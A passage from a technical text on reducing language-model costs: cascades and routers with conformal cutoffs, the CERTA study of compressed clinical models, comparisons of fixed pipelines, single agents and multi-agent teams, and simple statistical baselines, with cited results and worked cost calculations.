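A cascade runs the small model first and calls the larger one only if the small model's answer looks unreliable, whereas a router reads the message and chooses a model before any has answered.

*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) introduced the cascade for commercial language models. Its main example was to decide from a financial headline whether the price of gold was going up, going down or staying level, or whether the headline did not mention it. The cheapest model, GPT-J, answered first. A small scoring model then read the headline and the answer, and rated the answer's reliability from 0 to 1. If the score was above 0.96, the program kept the answer. Otherwise it asked a second model, J1-L, and kept that answer if it scored above 0.37. If neither answer passed, it asked GPT-4.

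The cascade cost 80 per cent less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5 per cent more accurate. It could beat GPT-4 because GPT-4 was wrong and GPT-J was right on about 6 per cent of the headlines. The paper's best-known result, a saving of up to 98 per cent at GPT-4's accuracy, also comes from the same set of headlines. Choosing one of four labels is easy, so the figure is weak evidence about savings on harder tasks.

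Routers and cascades have different costs. If the small model costs $c_S$ per case, the larger one costs $c_R$, and a share $e$ of cases goes to the larger one, the average costs are

$$C_{\text{router}} = (1-e)\,c_S + e\,c_R, \qquad C_{\text{cascade}} = c_S + e\,c_R$$

Every escalated case incurs the cost of both models. The cascade is therefore cheaper than using the larger model throughout only if the share of cases the small model handles alone exceeds $c_S/c_R$, the ratio of its cost per case to the larger model's. If the small model costs a quarter as much, it has to handle more than 25 per cent of the cases alone.

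Both formulas assume that escalated cases are not longer than the others, but hard requests are often longer. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) gives the example of a router that sends 2 per cent of requests to a model with 25 times the price of the cheaper one. If all requests are the same length, the router cuts the bill by a factor of 16.9. If that 2 per cent use 100 times as many tokens as the rest, the factor is only 1.46.

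A cascade has an advantage in accuracy because it can check the first model's answer before deciding whether to use the second. Suppose two models are each right half the time, independently of each other. Splitting the cases between them at random still gives 50 per cent accuracy. If a perfect check catches the first model's mistakes and the second model answers those cases, accuracy rises to 75 per cent.

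Real checks let some wrong answers through. Elbakoury and colleagues give the example of a small model that copies the date, account number and total from an invoice. A program can confirm that the date is valid and the total is a number, but a wrong account number passes as easily as the right one. An evaluation should therefore measure the error rate among the answers that the check accepts.

The larger model also receives only the cases that the small one couldn't handle, and its average accuracy can be misleading for those. For example, a larger model might get every easy question right and 20 per cent of the hard ones. If half the questions are easy, its overall accuracy is 60 per cent. Suppose a small model answers all the easy questions correctly and escalates all the hard ones to it. Someone who applied the 60 per cent to the escalated half would expect the cascade to be 80 per cent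 accurate, but its actual accuracy is 60 per cent, the same as the larger model alone.

### What routers achieve now

*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The five best methods differed by only 0.22 points on average. A simple method that picks the model that did best on similar past questions was always near the top. The best routers were still 10 to 30 points less accurate than an oracle, an imaginary router that always picks a model that will answer correctly if there is one.

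Lu and colleagues found that routers mostly learn which models are strong in general, and are poor at predicting which model will get a particular question right. Using about 13 times as much training data, a larger text encoder and more thorough training raised accuracy by only 1.24 points. Luck in the models' answers explains little of the gap between the routers and an oracle that picks the best model for each question. Scoring each model on the majority of ten attempts lowered the oracle's accuracy only from 82.7 to 81.7 per cent. They suggest giving the router part of an attempted answer, which would make it more like a cascade.

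In *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the best router chose among 13 leading models and matched the accuracy of GPT-5, the strongest single model, at 31.7 per cent lower cost. The FrugalGPT cascade did poorly at saving money without losing accuracy. OpenRouter, a commercial router that chooses from its own set of models, had an average accuracy 24.7 per cent below GPT-5's. Li and colleagues left out data sets that are easy for current models, so savings on a support desk's messages could well be larger.

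A router can also work without any large model. In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), Li and colleagues tested routers that chose among 20 models of about 7 billion parameters. The best single model averaged 68.0, the best router 71.9 and the oracle 91.6. The router's gain of about 4 points is modest, but it doesn't require keeping a frontier model available.

A high success rate for the small model doesn't mean that a router will save much money. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a case in which a small model is right 90 per cent of the time, a frontier model is right 99 per cent of the time, and the target is 98 per cent. If the router can't predict which requests the small model will get wrong, it has to send 89 per cent of them to the frontier model. If the frontier model costs 25 times as much, the bill falls by only about a tenth.

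Some routers aren't designed to favour small models. *Aragog* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) chooses a model again at each stage of a fixed pipeline, instead of assigning one to each call site in advance. Its accuracy stays within 2 per cent of the most expensive arrangement. It chooses partly by how busy each model is, which makes the pipeline faster, but it may use a large model for an easy step because that model is idle.

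### Choosing the cutoff

The usual cascade keeps the small model's answer if the model's confidence is above a cutoff. *Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) points out that language models are often confident when they are wrong, and that no formula gives the cutoff that would guarantee at most 5 per cent wrong answers.

Conformal risk control sets the cutoff from labelled examples instead. The company collects $n$ past cases with known answers, called the calibration set. For each possible cutoff $\lambda$, it counts the cases in which the small model would have kept a wrong answer. It then uses the lowest cutoff that satisfies

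$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda) \le \alpha - \frac{1-\alpha}{n}$$

where $L_i(\lambda)$ is 1 if the small model keeps a wrong answer on case $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable rate. With 1,000 cases and a 5 per cent limit, the right-hand side is 4.905 per cent, so the cutoff can let through up to 49 wrong answers. The chance that the next case gets a wrong answer from the small model is then at most 5 per cent, on average over the calibration sets that the company might have drawn.

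This guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). Cases drawn independently from the same unchanging traffic meet this condition.

The loss must also never rise as the cutoff rises. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows that the method can otherwise miss its target by almost any amount. The number of wrong answers the small model keeps meets this condition because a higher cutoff can't add to them, but the error rate among the answers it keeps does not, because a higher cutoff might remove a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

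These two rates can differ widely. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, give the example of a model that keeps 10 of 100 cases and gets 2 of those wrong. Those 2 errors are 2 per cent of all cases but 20 per cent of the cases it keeps. A model can therefore meet a low limit on the first rate and still be very unreliable on the cases it keeps. The limit may also be too loose to be useful. The paper's main comparison uses a limit of 45 per cent, which would allow wrong answers on nearly half of all questions.

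The Learn-then-Test method can limit the error rate among the kept answers. It tests each candidate cutoff against the assumption that its error rate is too high, and corrects for the number of cutoffs tried (*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, 2026).

### CERTA, step by step

Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, apply Learn-then-Test to compressed medical models. Their procedure, CERTA, decides when a model stored at 4 bits per parameter may replace the 16-bit original. The model's task is to accept or reject each piece of information, such as the name of a disease or the answer to a question, that another model has extracted from a patient's case summary.

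Lazem and Teahan tested eleven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 2,500 decisions from 2,484 patients. Half of the decisions were for calibration and half for testing, and no patient appeared in both sets. About half of the items were deliberately wrong, with a mismatched answer or category.

CERTA first runs the original and the compressed model on the calibration set and records where their decisions differ. It also records the compressed model's decision margin,

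$$m(x) = |z_{\text{accept}}(x) - z_{\text{reject}}(x)|$$

where $z$ is the score that the compressed model gives to each answer. (This margin has nothing to do with the non-inferiority margin.) A large value means that the model clearly prefers one answer.

CERTA then tries 50 thresholds. For each one, it counts the decisions with a margin at or above the threshold and the disagreements among them, and uses these counts to calculate an upper confidence limit on the disagreement rate. Each limit has 99.8 per cent confidence, so that all 50 hold together with at least 90 per cent confidence. CERTA uses the lowest threshold whose limit is no higher than the target, which was 5 per cent in the main analysis.

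For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, that threshold was 8.25. Of the 1,250 calibration decisions, 1,048 had a margin at least that large, and the two versions disagreed on 32 of them. The observed disagreement rate was 3.1 per cent, with an upper limit of 4.9 per cent.

In use, the compressed model decides every case first. If its margin reaches the threshold, its decision stands. Otherwise the case goes to the original model.

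With separate thresholds for accept and reject decisions, the share of test cases that CERTA escalated ranged from 1.1 to 20.2 per cent. Lazem and Teahan count a compressed decision as a quarter of the cost of an original one, because it uses 4 bits instead of 16. For Qwen2.5-72B, the compressed model kept 98.9 per cent of the decisions, so the cost relative to using the original throughout is

$$0.989 \times 25\% + 0.011 \times 100\% = 25.8\%$$

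For an escalated case, this formula counts only the original model's run. But the compressed model has to run on every case to produce a margin, so the cascade formula is more realistic. It gives 25 + 1.1 = 26.1 per cent. In the table, the difference between the two formulas is larger for models that escalate more.

| Model | Cases escalated | Cost in the study | Cost if escalated cases pay for both |
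|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.1% | 25.8% | 26.1% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-72B | 3.1% | 27.3% | 28.1% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 7.4% | 30.6% | 32.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.8% | 39.1% | 43.8% |
| MMed-Llama-3-8B | 20.2% | 40.2% | 45.2% |

These figures count bits, so they don't translate directly into money or time. The compressed 70-billion-parameter models handled about 5 prompts a second, compared with about 9 for versions whose parameters were rounded but still stored in 16 bits each. The compressed Qwen model needed 43.0 gigabytes of memory, 29 per cent of the original's 146.3, which is a slightly smaller saving than the bit count implies.

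The study's figures also come from an analysis that chooses and checks the thresholds on the same calibration decisions. The formal guarantee applies to a stricter version that uses different decisions for each step. In that version, the cost is 26.7 per cent for Qwen and up to 48.4 per cent for the other models.

The target matters much more. With a target of at most 1 per cent instead of 5, Qwen escalated 45.6 per cent of cases, and five of the eleven models had to escalate every case.

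Averaged over the models, the two versions disagreed on 45.3 per cent of the cases CERTA escalated and 2.9 per cent of the rest. The decision margin is therefore a useful predictor of disagreement, but more than half of the escalations changed nothing because the two versions agreed.

### A failure hidden by the average

Lazem and Teahan first used a single threshold for all of a model's decisions. Every model met the 5 per cent target overall. But of the items that the compressed OpenBioLLM-70B rejected and did not escalate, the original model would have kept 17.4 per cent.

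The problem didn't show in the average because this model rejects only about 7 per cent of items. Even a 17.4 per cent disagreement rate among those rejections adds only about 1 point to the overall rate. The 17.4 per cent figure is imprecise because it comes from no more than about 80 test decisions. Five other groups of decisions also failed, exceeding 5 per cent by smaller amounts.

The repair is to set separate thresholds for accept and reject decisions, and to escalate the whole group if no threshold meets the target. OpenBioLLM had only 91 reject decisions in its calibration set. Even with no disagreements among them, the upper limit on the disagreement rate would have been 7.3 per cent, too high to meet the target, so all its rejections went to the original. MMed-Llama-3.1-70B had 145, enough to pass in principle, but too many were disagreements, so its rejections went there too. The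 repair raised OpenBioLLM's escalation rate from 1.9 to 7.4 per cent.

Separate thresholds also help if the mix of cases changes. With the single threshold, OpenBioLLM's disagreement rate rose to 9.5 per cent when Lazem and Teahan raised the share of reject decisions to half. With separate thresholds, no model's rate exceeded 3.9 per cent at any mix they tried. This works only if the cases within each group stay similar.

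A company has to choose the groups itself, using only information available before escalation. At the support desk, that includes the queue the classifier chose but not whether a message reports fraud. Suppose the classifier sends 150 messages a day to the general questions queue, and a separate threshold for that queue limits disagreement to 5 per cent. That allows 7 errors a day. All 7 could be among the about 30 fraud reports that arrive each day, so the company still needs the separate limit on missed fraud.

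### What the certificate does not cover

CERTA limits only the average rate over the cases that the compressed model keeps, so its "certificate" does not guarantee each decision. A decision with a large margin can still be wrong.

CERTA also limits disagreement with the original model, not error, so a compressed model can pass by repeating the original's mistakes. Lazem and Teahan checked accuracy separately, on two sets of medical texts in which people had marked the names of diseases. Compression changed the F1 score by 0.045 on average, sometimes raising it, but OpenBioLLM's score fell by 0.132 on one set. How often CERTA relied on a compressed model was a poor predictor of how well that model kept its accuracy on this other task.

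A team that has the correct answers for its calibration cases can limit errors directly. Dou and colleagues ask the small model the same question 16 times and discard any answer that appears less often than a cutoff based on those cases. If exactly one answer is left, the system uses it. Otherwise, it escalates the question to the larger model. For example, if the small model answers A ten times, B four times, and C and D once each, a cutoff of half the attempts leaves only A. A cutoff of one-fifth leaves A and B, so the system escalates. The method needs a fixed list of possible answers, which the support desk has, but running the small model 16 times per message reduces the saving.

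Like the rule of three, both methods assume that future cases resemble the sample, which here is the calibration set. An attacker can break this assumption by sending a message that the small model gets wrong with high confidence.

CERTA is also weaker evidence about capability than the study's title suggests. Storing a 72-billion-parameter model at 4 bits doesn't change its number of parameters, and it keeps most of the original's abilities. The study shows that most of these decisions don't need the original's numerical precision. The same procedure could test a much smaller model against a large one, but the two would probably disagree more often, so more cases would be passed to the large model.

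The larger model has to stay reachable whichever substitute is used. Lazem and Teahan stress that this is true even for a substitute that escalated nothing in the test, since a later case might still need the larger model. Keeping both versions of Qwen loaded would take up 189 gigabytes, more than the original alone. The hospital could instead run the original on a remote server, but then the patient's details would leave the hospital's machines whenever a case was escalated.

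Escalation reduces how often the larger model runs, but the system still has that model's capability. The support desk could remove the larger model by sending uncertain messages to a person instead. At 3,000 messages a day, a clerk would have to sort 30 if the classifier escalated 1 per cent, and 600 if it escalated 20 per cent.

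## Using a fixed pipeline or a single agent in place of autonomous agents

The support desk can also keep its frontier model but run it in a fixed pipeline instead of letting it choose each step. An agent handling a refund might read old tickets, look up the order, check the policy and go back to the tickets, while a fixed pipeline would take the same steps in the same order for every refund. Because both designs can use the same model, comparing them tests autonomy separately from capability.

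### A controlled test of autonomy

The clean version of this experiment changes only who chooses the next step, the model or a programmer. The agent and the pipeline use the same model $M$ and the same tools $T$, have the same spending limit $B$, and work on the same cases. The value of autonomy is then

$$A = Q_P(\text{agent} \mid M,T,B) - Q_P(\text{pipeline} \mid M,T,B)$$

A non-inferiority test can treat the agent as the reference system and the pipeline as its substitute. $A$ is then the performance lost by replacing the agent with the pipeline. If the largest plausible value of $A$ is below the test's margin, the task doesn't need an agent. A pipeline's failure is weaker evidence that the task does need one, because the programmer may just have chosen a poor order of steps.

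Unequal budgets make the comparison unfair because most systems improve with more attempts. An agent that spends five times as much as a pipeline may do better only because of the extra spending, and the pipeline might catch up if it could answer several times and keep the most common answer. Yang and Shi (2026) review earlier work on automatically designed teams of agents in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*. Most of these teams did worse than one model that answered five times, and some cost ten times as much.

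What the budget counts also matters. In Yang and Shi's pilot, a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote, because each new call includes the whole conversation so far. A limit on total tokens would mostly penalise rereading, so they limited only the tokens their team of agents wrote. They ran the single agent without a limit and based the team's limit on how much the single agent wrote. A company might prefer to match the systems by cost in money.

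Unequal tuning distorts this comparison, as it does a comparison between two models, and is harder to spot than an unequal budget. Tools designed as pipeline steps can also give the pipeline an advantage.

### Nineteen tasks with and without a fixed order

Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, ran an experiment close to this one on 19 tasks, using DeepSeek-V3.1 throughout. Over about six weeks, each member of the team took one to three tasks and built a set of tools and a fixed workflow for each. Some tools were ordinary code, and others were "pseudo-tools", which look like ordinary tools to the caller but make a separate model call that receives only the text it needs.

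The agent was a ReAct loop, in which the model writes a thought, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats until it answers. It had the same tools as the workflow and a default prompt made from the task description. The researchers also gave the model this prompt in one call without tools, and they wrote and tuned a separate prompt for each task. The table shows some of the scores, most of which are the share of correct answers.

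| Task | Fixed workflow | Agent loop | Plain call | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on financial reports | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| US income tax | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Hospital records | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Airline baggage fees | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Working out dates | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Questions on a small table | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
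| Arithmetic with tables | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Retail customer service | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Mean of all 19 tasks | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Cost per 100 cases | $0.70 | $1.66 | $0.44 | $0.46 |

The workflow scored higher than the agent on 12 of the 19 tasks and cost less than half as much. The researchers chose the tasks partly by interest and expertise, so they are not a random sample. If they were, the 90 per cent interval for the workflow's average lead would run from about 2 to 14 points. Financial reports and income tax account for just over half of the total lead, and without them the average lead is about 4 points.

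The agent had the larger budget, so budget can't explain why it lost. Unequal tuning might, because Kumar and colleagues refined the workflows by hand but left the agent on its default prompt, and many of its tool calls failed because the model wrote them incorrectly.

Another experiment supports this suspicion. Software grouped the reasoning steps in records of earlier runs and turned the most common ones into new pseudo-tools. With these, the loop's average on eight tasks rose from 0.44 to 0.54, close to the hand-built workflows' 0.55. The loop then cost $11.17 per 100 cases, compared with $0.49 for the workflows, although most of the $11.17 came from a single task.

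The agent led on seven tasks, two of them by only 0.01. On six of the seven, the tuned prompt beat the agent or came within 5 points of it, so those six hardly needed tools, let alone a choice of tools. The seventh was retail customer service, where the system has to look up and change orders while talking to a customer. The agent led there by 2 cases out of 54.

The tuned prompt's average of 0.56 includes two tasks that can't be done with a prompt alone, because they require access to a hospital's records or a shop's orders. On the other 17 tasks, it averaged 0.62, compared with 0.63 for the workflow and 0.55 for the agent. Much of the tuned prompt's advantage over the plain call came from instructions that set out a procedure. The order of steps can therefore go in the prompt instead of the program, at least for tasks that fit in one call.

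Kumar and colleagues also tried an intermediate design, in which the model writes a complete plan as code for each case and the program then runs it. This design averaged 0.49, lower than the loop. In retail service it scored 0.15, probably because the model can't plan a conversation before hearing what the customer says. But on income tax it scored 0.43, far above the loop's 0.15.

A model can write the workflow instead of a person. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro read failed cases and revise a workflow over several rounds. On three kinds of logic puzzle, the resulting workflows averaged 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the hand-built ones. The 0.73 is somewhat inflated because it uses the best round for each kind of puzzle, selected by its score on the same cases. On some other tasks, the revised workflows replaced every model call with ordinary code.

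### Fixing software bugs without an agent

The best-known case for a fixed pipeline comes from 2024, when many research groups were building agents to repair software. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether the job needed agents at all. Their system always takes the same steps:

1. **Locate.** The model reads the bug report and a tree of the project's file names, and lists the files that probably need changes. A search for similar text adds more files. The model then sees the headings of the classes and functions in those files, picks the relevant ones, and reads their full code to choose where to edit.
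2. **Repair.** The model writes several candidate patches, each as a short edit.
3. **Validate.** The model writes several tests that should reproduce the bug, and the program runs them on the original code to choose one. It uses this test and the project's existing tests to rank the patches, and submits the best.

Agentless fixed 96 of the 300 bugs (32 per cent) in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, for an average of $0.70 each. No open-source agent had done better at the time. OpenAI used the pipeline to demonstrate the coding ability of GPT-4o and o1.

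Xia and colleagues gave several reasons why agents struggled. Badly designed or misused tools wasted calls. Models were also poor at discarding misleading information, so one wrong step could affect everything after it. And because an agent could take 30 or 40 turns, developers had difficulty finding the turn where it went wrong.

This study compared whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of autonomy. The agents had their own tools and prompts, and an agent could also write several patches and use tests to choose between them. Xia and colleagues also found faults in the benchmark, where 4.3 per cent of the bug reports contained the exact fix and 10 per cent lacked information needed to solve the problem.

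The simple baseline in this field is now itself an agent. SWE-bench's "Bash Only" ranking compares models in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal loop that gives the model only a command line. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) report that single agents solved more than 45 per cent of tasks with most of the eight models they tried on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems.

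That figure can't be compared directly with Agentless's 32 per cent, because the models and problems differ and Kim and colleagues used only 20 problems per model. But the argument against agents relied largely on the weaknesses of 2024 models, and current ones can keep track of much longer tasks. A pipeline like Agentless also can't go back for a file its first step missed, however good the model is. A fair test today would run the pipeline and the minimal loop on the same current model.

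### Searching documents

A support desk that answers questions from its manuals would probably use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches documents and gives the model the passages it finds. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) compares a fixed pipeline with an agent for this kind of work.

The pipeline compares a question with sample questions to decide whether it needs a search. It then uses a model to rewrite the question, runs the search, and re-ranks the results with a small model. The agent has one search tool, and the model chooses whether to use it, what to search for and whether to search again. In the table, the ranking score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top.

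| Step | Measure | Pipeline | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to search: finance questions | F1 | 95.7 | 98.8 |
| Deciding to search: grammar forum | F1 | 96.6 | 99.8 |
| Deciding to search: fact-checking | F1 | 87.9 | 64.6 |
| Rewriting the question (four collections) | Ranking score | 52.8 | 55.6 |
| Refining the results (two collections) | Ranking score | 49.5 | 43.9 |

The agent did very badly at deciding when to check facts. Ferrazzi and colleagues attribute this to unnecessary searches, but their figures suggest that it searched too little, since it ran a search for only 49.3 per cent of the claims that needed one. A stricter prompt, or a rule that every factual claim triggers a search, might fix that.

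Searching again brought little benefit. The agent searched again in about 10 per cent of cases, and on average 53 per cent of the documents it retrieved were the same as before. Overall, it used 3.3 times as many input tokens and 1.9 times as many output tokens as the pipeline, and took 1.5 times as long.

The agent's clearest advantage was wording searches to suit each question, which raised the ranking score on one broad set of questions from 43.9 to 51.7. Rewording searches doesn't seem to require a loop, because a pipeline could make one model call at a set point to decide whether and how to rewrite the question, then re-rank the results as before. Ferrazzi and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches but did not test a combination.

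### Where agents did better

Agents have a stronger case when the relevant material is scattered through far more text than a model can use well. In *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 231 faulty networks. The largest network has 754 devices, and the settings can reach 200,000 lines. On average, the faults change less than 1 per cent of the lines.

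The agent could list the devices, read their settings, and make or undo edits. Some versions also had a checking tool that simulates the network's traffic. The alternative was a single call that included as many of the settings as would fit. The fix score below is the number of requirements the repair restored, divided by the number that were either broken beforehand or broken by the repair. The second-to-last column gives the share that the repair broke.

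| GPT-5 mini | Fix score | Newly broken | Cost per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 33.9% | 13.3% | $0.018 |
| Agent, up to 30 steps | 45.2% | 4.4% | $0.091 |
| Agent with checking tool, up to 10 steps | 28.5% | 2.0% | $0.023 |
| Agent with checking tool, up to 20 steps | 42.7% | 0.9% | $0.050 |

The agent without the checking tool made more repairs and broke fewer requirements than the single call, at about five times the cost. With the tool and a limit of 20 steps, the agent kept most of the improvement at less than three times the single call's cost. Breaking fewer requirements may matter more to a network operator than the extra repairs.

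The comparison with a single call doesn't show how much of this came from autonomy. A fixed pipeline could ask the model for a repair, run the simulation, and send the errors back for a second attempt. Asadli and colleagues did not test such a pipeline, but they did remove one of the agent's choices by supplying all the material at the start instead of letting the model request it. This raised GPT-5 mini's fix score from 40.8 to 49.1 per cent. The score of the smaller Qwen3.5-9B fell from 20.0 to 14.8 per cent, probably because that model performs badly on very long prompts.

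*When Do Agents Help?* (Metzger, 2026) also found that the benefit of using an agent depended on text length. The task was to match each segment of a classical text in Pāli, Sanskrit, Hebrew or Tibetan with the corresponding words of an English translation. On 452 fairly short texts, a single call recovered 93.4 per cent of the human editors' matches, and an agent with the same model recovered 93.9 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the agent's advantage runs from −0.02 to 1.17 points, so the single call would pass a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin.

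It would fail under a stricter marking rule. In 15 texts, the single call's output failed an automatic check, usually because the model had altered the English it was supposed to copy, for example by adding a quotation mark. If those outputs get no credit, the single call falls 7.3 points behind. The agent avoided the problem in nearly every text by writing code to extract the passages. A programmer could build the same safeguard into a pipeline by having the model return the passages' positions and using ordinary code to copy them.

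Metzger then used ten complete Pāli discourses, including the notes and headings from the publisher's online versions. The longest was about 6,600 words in English.

| Set-up | Whole discourses | Pieces of about 850 words |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 71.5% | 93.4% |
| Agent | 84.3% | 93.5% |
| Agent with a second model reviewing its work | 92.1% | 93.6% |

Almost all of the agent's advantage came from the three discourses with the most segments, and it disappeared when Metzger cut the texts into pieces. A fixed pipeline is well suited to this cutting, but it would also have to find the right English for each piece without the editors' own matches, which Metzger used. The agent may still be the easier choice for long texts until someone shows that a program can do this matching reliably.

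### One agent or a team

Some systems divide the work among several agents, each with its own instructions. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work separately and a last step combines their answers. A centralised team has a coordinator, a decentralised team has agents that debate one another, and a hybrid team has a coordinator and some direct discussion between agents. The study covered nine models and six benchmarks, 260 combinations in all. The table gives each team's average score relative to the single agent's.

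| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the extremes to whether the work can be divided into parts. Several agents can study different aspects of a company's finances at the same time, but in Minecraft each step depends on the one before. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent can already see the inventory.

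The budgets were only roughly equal. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of iterations, but according to Yang and Shi, the centralised teams took 27.7 turns on average and the single agents 7.2. Some of the large gain in financial analysis could come from the extra turns.

The study is best known for a rule that teams help only when a single agent's accuracy is below about 45 per cent. The rule comes from an equation fitted to all the results. With each quantity measured in standard deviations from its average, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

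$$0.040 - 0.236\,p$$

where $p$ is the single agent's accuracy. The effect turns negative when $p$ exceeds $0.040/0.236 \approx 0.17$ standard deviations above average, which corresponds to about 45 per cent. The $-0.236$ is no longer statistically significant after a correction for results that are related to each other, and Kim and colleagues offer the rule as practical guidance, not a law.

Yang and Shi tested the rule on customer service tasks from an airline, a shop and a phone company, with a language model playing the customer. They compared a single agent with a team of three agents using the same model: a coordinator that talked to the customer, an agent that read and changed the database, and an adviser on company policy. The team's token limit was four times the amount that was enough for the single agent in three-quarters of its conversations.

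The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the study's basic checks, and about the same in the other. In two of the 13, the single agent's accuracy was clearly below 45 per cent, so the rule predicted that a team would help. Accuracy fell instead, from 32.7 to 19.3 per cent and from 34.0 to 12.0 per cent. With the token limit removed, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times the typical number of tokens.

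The team was seriously handicapped, however, because its coordinator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the coordinator's orders for changes exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix that raised this to 13 of 18 orders in a small trial, but did not repeat the main experiment with it. In the tied combination, switching the simulated customer to the benchmark's usual model also gave the team a 10-point lead. The results are a good reason to test a single agent first, but they don't rule out a better-designed team.

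Many systems that developers call teams have much less autonomy than the word suggests. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), code sets the order in which one model takes on several roles, such as writer and reviewer. To test whether these roles need separate conversations, the researchers took workflows that a search program had designed and ran all the roles in a single conversation, adding each role's instructions when its turn came.

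With GPT-4o mini, scores on five of the six benchmarks stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, while the score on HotpotQA fell from 72.1 to 68.4. The estimated cost of all six benchmarks fell from $6.28 to $4.09, assuming the provider can reuse its processing of earlier text and doesn't charge for it again. On an open model, where the researchers could measure speed directly, the time per problem barely changed. The experiment shows that separate "agents" are often unnecessary, but it doesn't test whether the model should choose the order of the steps, because both versions are fixed pipelines in the sense used here.

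### Which tasks repay autonomy

Kim and colleagues define an "agentic" task as one where interaction brings a large enough gain over the best single call:

$$\frac{\max_{\pi} E[R_\pi] - \max_{g} E[R_g]}{\max_{\pi} E[R_\pi]} > \delta$$

Here $\pi$ is any system that can act, observe the result and act again, $g$ is any single call, $R$ is the score and $\delta$ is a threshold chosen for the task. In such tasks, some of the necessary information is hidden at first, and later actions depend on what earlier ones reveal. A task's label can change over time, because a better model may do in one call what used to take many.

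But a task can need interaction without needing autonomy. In Kumar and colleagues' retail service task, a plain model call scores 80 per cent lower than the agent, so the task is clearly agentic by this definition. The fixed workflow scores only 7 per cent lower. It uses one model call to choose among several sequences that a programmer prepared for the main kinds of request, then follows the chosen one. It can still query the database and respond to what it finds.

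An autonomous agent is more likely to help when a task has too many possible sequences of steps to program in advance. In a faulty network, the settings on one device may point to any of hundreds of others, and a programmer can't write a branch for each. The agent also needs useful feedback, because it has little basis for choosing its next step if it can't tell whether the last one worked. Even then, GPT-5 mini's results with preloaded settings suggest that some choices may be better left to the program.

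A company that already runs an agent can search its logs for sequences of steps that could be fixed in advance. Suppose 80 per cent of successful refunds use the same tools in the same order, and another 10 per cent add a check for a damaged item. Two fixed sequences would cover 90 per cent of those refunds, and the rest could go to the agent or a clerk. The logs may also contain steps that the agent didn't need, so the programmer should try removing each step in turn. The company then has to test the pipeline on new cases, including some that fit neither sequence, to see whether it passes those cases on or forces them through a sequence anyway.

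## Using conventional code or statistics in place of a language model

A fixed pipeline still calls a language model at set points, but conventional code or statistics may be able to replace some of those calls and would cost almost nothing to run. A team with labelled examples can fit a simple statistical predictor to them, as the support desk could with the thousands of messages its staff have already sorted. A team with only a log of a model's answers can try to write a program that reproduces them, such as a short function that finds the order number in a complaint.

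### Fitting a simple predictor to data

In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well simple predictors perform on 36 scientific tasks. The tasks come from papers in Nature, Science, Cell and related journals. Each paper introduced a deep-learning method (a neural network with many layers) to predict something such as how well a molecule dissolves or how strongly a drug binds to a protein.

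The researchers gave the data for each task to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and asked it to build a reasonable baseline. The model had no internet access, graphics processor or pretrained models, and could write only one script, which had 30 minutes to run on four processor cores. The researchers ran five separate attempts at each task and scored the predictions on test data whose answers were withheld from the model.

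Their measure, simple baseline strength, is the share of the published method's advantage over a trivial predictor that the baseline recovers:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{M_{\text{baseline}} - M_{\text{trivial}}}{M_{\text{deep}} - M_{\text{trivial}}}$$

Here $M$ is the score on the test data, and the trivial predictor does something like always guessing the average. A strength of 0 means the baseline is no better than the trivial predictor, and a strength of 1 means it matches the published method. On a task that predicts finger forces from neural recordings, the trivial predictor's typical error was 5.59 and the published network's was 1.95. The baseline had a strength of 1.01, so its error was about 1.91.

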